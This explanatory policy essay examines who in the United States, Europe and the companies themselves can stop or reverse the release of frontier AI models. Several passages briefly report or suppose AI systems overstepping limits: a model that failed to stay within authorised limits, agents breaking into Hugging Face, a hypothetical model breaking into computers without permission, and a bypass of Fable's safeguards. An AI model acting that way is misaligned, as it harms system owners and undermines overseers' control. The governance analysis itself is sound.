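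The officials may still be able to stop it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its new Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without an export licence, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, though Lutnick had not ordered it to, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains. The government said a partner company had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the flaw was less serious than the government did. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards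 are in place", according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls four days later.

This case shows how fast one official can act. Anthropic turned the models off the same day, whereas Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Congress was still far from agreeing on any safeguards in mid-September. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 18 days of controls prevented attacks or wrongly kept the models from users. OpenAI accepted a similar request to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default."

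Export controls also suited the problem poorly, because a company that could check its customers' nationality might have kept selling to Americans, including criminals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the head of the federal personnel office. They are to review how agencies learn about hacks and other AI incidents and recommend better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"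 to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force cannot itself stop an AI release. Its report is due in 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

The group has four leaders and resembles a commission, but it works for Trump. He picked all four, they report to him and his chief of staff, and he can dismiss any of them, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency at the centre of *Trump v. Slaughter*. The group isn't an expert panel either. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

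Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high." He thinks a country that leads in AI can handle the dangers better than one that has to react to an adversary's models. This is probably the best reason to keep the decision close to the president, who also has to deal with the adversary. But it gives the force two jobs, winning a race and protecting the public, and the Atomic Energy Commission struggled with a similar pair. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate task force that the Justice Department announced in November to coordinate its AI cases. Prosecutors can punish people who misuse a model, but usually only after its release.

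### Company leaders, boards and auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries Trump's signature but leaves the decision with the companies. He signed the one-page agreement on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

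1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing else binds the companies to it, and none of the four layers requires them to cancel a release. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits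 that measured different things.

Companies sometimes hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because it could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

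The main reason to leave the decision with companies is that their own staff see dangerous behaviour first and can stop a model before any official knows it exists. Both companies also accepted a commercial cost. But cautious decisions like these make the news, while outsiders may not learn of a careless one until something goes wrong. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview, and that the next such model may come from a company with less careful leaders. Two months later Lutnick did find an awkward way to stop a release.

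The board of directors is the obvious check on a chief executive because it can usually dismiss them, but shareholders elect most boards, and a delayed model costs shareholders money. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the trust as an example and says the industry should look for arrangements that go further. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

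Boards may also be less independent of the president than they look. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and its board was deciding who should run the company. Still, a president who can change that kind of decision might also persuade a board not to delay a model.

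Outside evaluators' judgement could depend less on the company's revenue. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Working alongside the engineers, evaluators may see a problem months before release, when it is easier to fix. How much this helps depends on what happens when they object. Evaluators who can tell only the chief executive are in much the same position as the scientists who advised Truman against the hydrogen bomb, but the company at least has to answer them if they can go to a regulator or the public. They also have a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract from whoever pays them.

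### Regulators in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest in giving an institution power over advanced models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document what the models can do and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious threats to public health or safety. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

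However, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Just Security also criticises the act for not specifying how far a company must reduce a risk. The Commission and a developer could argue about that for months while people used the model.

American state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do not let officials halt a release. California's law defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage, yet a company facing a risk on that scale only has to report on its precautions. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October California passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation could fix a weakness in the White House accord, under which a company might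 hire the least demanding auditor. An audit that finds problems gives journalists, investors and courts evidence to act on, but the model may already be on sale by the time they do.

### Proposals for a stronger regulator

Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. Independent testers would check models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He would limit its power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, an understandable concern since his company was then in court against the Pentagon. He says AI may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft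 and need stricter control, but he would regulate the present dangers first.

A regulator like this would hold the least careful company to the same standard as the most careful one, which no company's board can do. But it might not be very independent. The president appoints the FAA's single administrator, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a bipartisan commission might be little more independent. The regulator would also take time to create. Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change completely in that time.

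Two bills would each give one official emergency power over advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, reported in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would require audits and transparency reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

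One official is enough to order a stop, which is easier to undo than a release. But the president can fire both secretaries. If the president cares most about beating China, the secretaries may never issue an order, and neither bill's emergency power would help. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, did not mention this problem to Nolan's readers, but she wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

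Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, proposes an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. OpenAI's plan, published in June, would build federal rules from recent state laws, as Khan (2026) explains in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology.

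None of these could stop a company in another country. An AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency might, and OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023. Its inspectors would probably track the specialised chips that only a handful of firms make, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. With only the atomic agency's powers, it could report a violation but not end it. It would also need both leading AI powers to join, but Cybernews reports that Trump said on 29 September he did not want to work with Chinese president Xi Jinping on governing AI.

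The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to pass a typical bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to enact it over Trump's veto. But they don't all agree, and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democratic plans that range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one for banks. It predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. Those would at least make companies explain their decisions.

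Democrats have yet to decide which part of Congress should do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership on 1 December against a rival who had backed a joint committee of both chambers, like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946 to 1977. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. That might produce a stronger bill, but one less likely to win the support of four Republican senators.

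### One release under each decider

The table covers the main arrangements that exist or that someone has proposed.

| Decider | Status in December 2026 | What it can stop | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary, through export controls | In force | Foreign nationals' access to a model | President, with the Senate's consent | President, courts |
| Federal review before release | In force, voluntary | Nothing, unless the company agrees to wait | President, directly or through his officials | The company, by going ahead |
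| Super Intelligence Force | In force | Nothing on its own authority | President | President |
| Company leaders and board | In force | Any work on the company's own models | Mostly shareholders | Shareholders, or a government with legal power |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Promised | Nothing directly | The company | The company |
| European Commission | In force | Availability in the EU | National governments and the European Parliament | EU courts |
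| State governments | In force, New York from January | No releases, but they can enforce reporting or audit duties | State voters | Congress, courts |
| Commerce secretary, under the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Development, internal use and release | President, with the Senate's consent | President, courts |
| Regulator modelled on the FAA | Proposed | Release, including after the fact | Probably the president, with the Senate's consent | Courts, or the president by dismissing its head |

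A hypothetical company plans to launch an AI model in a month. The model finds security flaws better than any other model, and in late tests it twice broke into a computer it had no permission to use. Some engineers think they have fixed this, but others aren't sure.

If the president's officials decide, they can compare the test results with secret intelligence about foreign hackers, which the company never sees, and answer within days. This fails if the company doesn't volunteer the model, or if it plans to publish the weights and so falls outside the review. It also fails if the president wants an American lead badly enough to accept the risk. Officials could also refuse a safe release because the president dislikes the company, and if they relied on a secret test, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had refused for safety or for revenge.

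If the company decides, the engineers who saw the break-ins can speak to the chief executive directly. The outside auditor confirms that the monitoring caught the break-ins, and the board committee then receives a report that the engineers have fixed the fault. Every layer of the White House accord has worked as intended, but the company can still release a model that half its engineers distrust, and is more likely to if a rival plans to launch a similar model the week before.

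The kind of regulator Amodei describes would have an independent tester repeat the company's tests, and the company could not launch the model until it passed, whatever its rival did. But the company may understand the tests better than the regulator does. A long review would also leave hospitals and banks exposed to attackers when they could have been using the model to find their own security flaws.

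Just Security's proposed regulator might also act too late, because it would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, so the regulator would have had no say over it. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, and the August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. Without such a rule, the company alone makes the decisions during the months when a model is already running on the company's own computers.
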